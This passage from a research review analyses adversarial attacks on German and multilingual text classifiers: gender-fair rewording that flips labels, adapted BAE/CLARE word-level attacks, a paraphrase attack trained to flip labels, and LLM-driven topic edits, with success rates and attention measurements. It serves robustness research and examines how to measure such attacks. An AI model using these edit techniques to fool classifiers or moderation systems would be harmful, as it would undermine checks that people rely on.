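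A flip in Lou can also turn a wrong label into a correct one. Forms that name or include all genders raised average performance in 17 of 20 combinations of model type and strategy. Neutral wording and De-e, which change the text more, did so in only 5 of 10. Waldis and colleagues suggest that rewording may weaken misleading associations that a model learned in training.

The gender star, colon and gap (an underscore) provide unusually clean evidence that form matters. Waldis and colleagues created the colon and gap versions automatically from the star version, so only one character differs and the meaning is the same. Yet the underscore caused fewer flips than the other two. These forms leave hardly any room for argument about shades of meaning, unlike synonyms such as "clever" and "ingenious". Although some readers might see gender-fair language as a hint about the writer's politics, which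 could matter for stance, that would not explain a difference between a colon and an underscore.

### German and English in the same classifier

A multilingual classifier uses the same weights for several languages, which makes comparisons between languages fairer. In *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) attacked a multilingual DistilBERT with Amazon reviews in English, German, French and Spanish, and with tweets in these languages and Arabic. They adapted two English attacks, BAE and CLARE, by replacing the masked language model and the sentence encoder with multilingual versions. They also had to drop the attacks' restrictions on stop words and parts of speech, because these depended on the language.

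Their own attack rewrites the whole sentence, using a paraphrase model further trained to produce texts that flip the label. During this training, other models reward similar meaning and penalize a change of language. An edited text counts as a validated success if it flips the label and meets minimum scores for similarity, fluency and language.

The adapted word-level attacks did worse on German than on the other European languages. Roth and colleagues attribute this partly to the shorter German test texts, in which replacing one token has a larger effect on the fluency score, so more edits fail the threshold. The lower success rate therefore does not show that the classifier is more robust in German.

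The thresholds also don't guarantee a good edit. Both word-level attacks changed the tweet "Heute Abend dann noch Haare färben und Sport machen :D" ("Dyeing my hair and working out later tonight :D") by turning the smiley into ":Roman" (German for "novel"). The label went from positive to neutral, and the edit passed even the stricter fluency threshold, with a similarity of 0.99. But the smiley was the only clear sign of a good mood, so "neutral" is a sensible label for the edited tweet.

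The paraphrase attack also makes mistakes. It changed "Super, hilft schnell" ("Great, helps quickly") to "Irgendetwas, das ist schnell" ("Something, that is quick"), which drops both the praise and the mention of help. When Roth and colleagues trained it without the language check, it produced "Solch ein ayuda!", which contains the Spanish word for "help".

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison because it uses the same texts in each language. Three large language models edited sentences to change the topic that a multilingual BERT assigned to them. The models identified the words that seemed most influential and replaced them. They edited German texts directly, and also edited the English versions and translated the results into German. The table shows how often the predicted topic changed.

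| Editing model | English | German, edited directly | German, translated from English edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 77.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma3-27B | 87.8% | 79.4% | 90.2% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 87.3% | 78.4% | 86.3% |

Direct edits in German changed the label 8 to 15 percentage points less often than edits in English. The gap almost disappears when the edited English sentences are translated into German. This suggests that the classifier's label is about as easy to change in German as in English, and that the language models were worse at editing German. But the translated versions differ more from the original German texts, so the translation itself may have caused some of the label changes. Translating unedited English sentences in the same way would show how many it caused.

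Wang and colleagues also found that the models edited similar words in English, German and Spanish, so the choice of which words to edit may carry over between languages better than the choice of replacements. But because these edits are meant to change the topic, a new label is often correct, and the rates cannot be compared with those of attacks meant to preserve the meaning.

### Importance scores on German text

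No published study seems to have measured importance scores for German texts before and after a word-level edit flips the label. The German studies from 2025 and 2026 measure label changes, answers, pronouns or compounds instead. The two closest results, a figure by Khan and colleagues and the attention measurements in Lou, are older and concern different questions.

Khan and colleagues mark the importance of each token in a few posts and observe that importance is much more spread out in the edited versions, but they give no numbers. More importantly, the scores come from classifiers retrained to abstain on edited texts, not from the original classifiers that the edits had fooled, and the figure shows cases that the retrained classifiers answered correctly. The scores for the two versions of a post may also explain different labels, since the correct answer is "abstain" for the edited version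 and an ordinary label for the original. Detecting edits may give a model good reason to use many words.

Subwords could also account for some of the spreading. Let $p_i$ be token $i$'s share of the total absolute importance. The effective number of important tokens is then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Suppose three words have importance shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. One divided by the sum of the squared shares is then 2.3. If an edit makes the tokeniser split the first word into three pieces with shares of 0.2 each, the result rises to 5, although each word is as important as before. Adding up the shares of each word's pieces first brings it back to 2.3. Khan and colleagues note that the tokens in their figure are often parts of words, so this effect could be large for misspelled words and compounds.

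Lou contains measurements from models whose labels flipped. Waldis and colleagues recorded the model's certainty and the attention from the position used for the prediction to the input tokens. The table shows the average changes after rewording, in percentage points. The certainty figures cover only the fine-tuned classifiers.

| | Label stayed the same | Label flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.35 | −10.0 |
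| Highest attention on one token | +0.37 | +1.14 |
| Variation in attention | +0.08 | +0.23 |

The roughly 10-point fall in certainty may understate how much the model's output changed when a label flipped. Before rewording, certainty averaged 90.6% for texts whose label later flipped and 95.7% for the others. If certainty means the probability of whichever label the model predicts, the flipped texts' average of about 80.6% after rewording refers to the new label. In a two-label task, the old label's average probability would then have dropped from 90.6% to about 19.4%, or by about 71 points.

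The rise in attention is smaller than it may seem because texts whose label later flipped already had a higher maximum before rewording, 12.0% compared with 10.3%. High attention on one token may therefore be a sign that a text is easy to flip, not just a result of the flip. Attention is unsigned, so the rise also doesn't show which label the token supported.

Waldis and colleagues measured attention only on tokens that the rewording left unchanged, so that the before and after lists would have the same length. This excludes the reworded noun, and the other tokens can gain attention simply because the noun loses some. If the noun's share fell from 20% to 12% and the rest kept their proportions, a token with 12% would rise to 13.2%, which is about the size of the reported increase.
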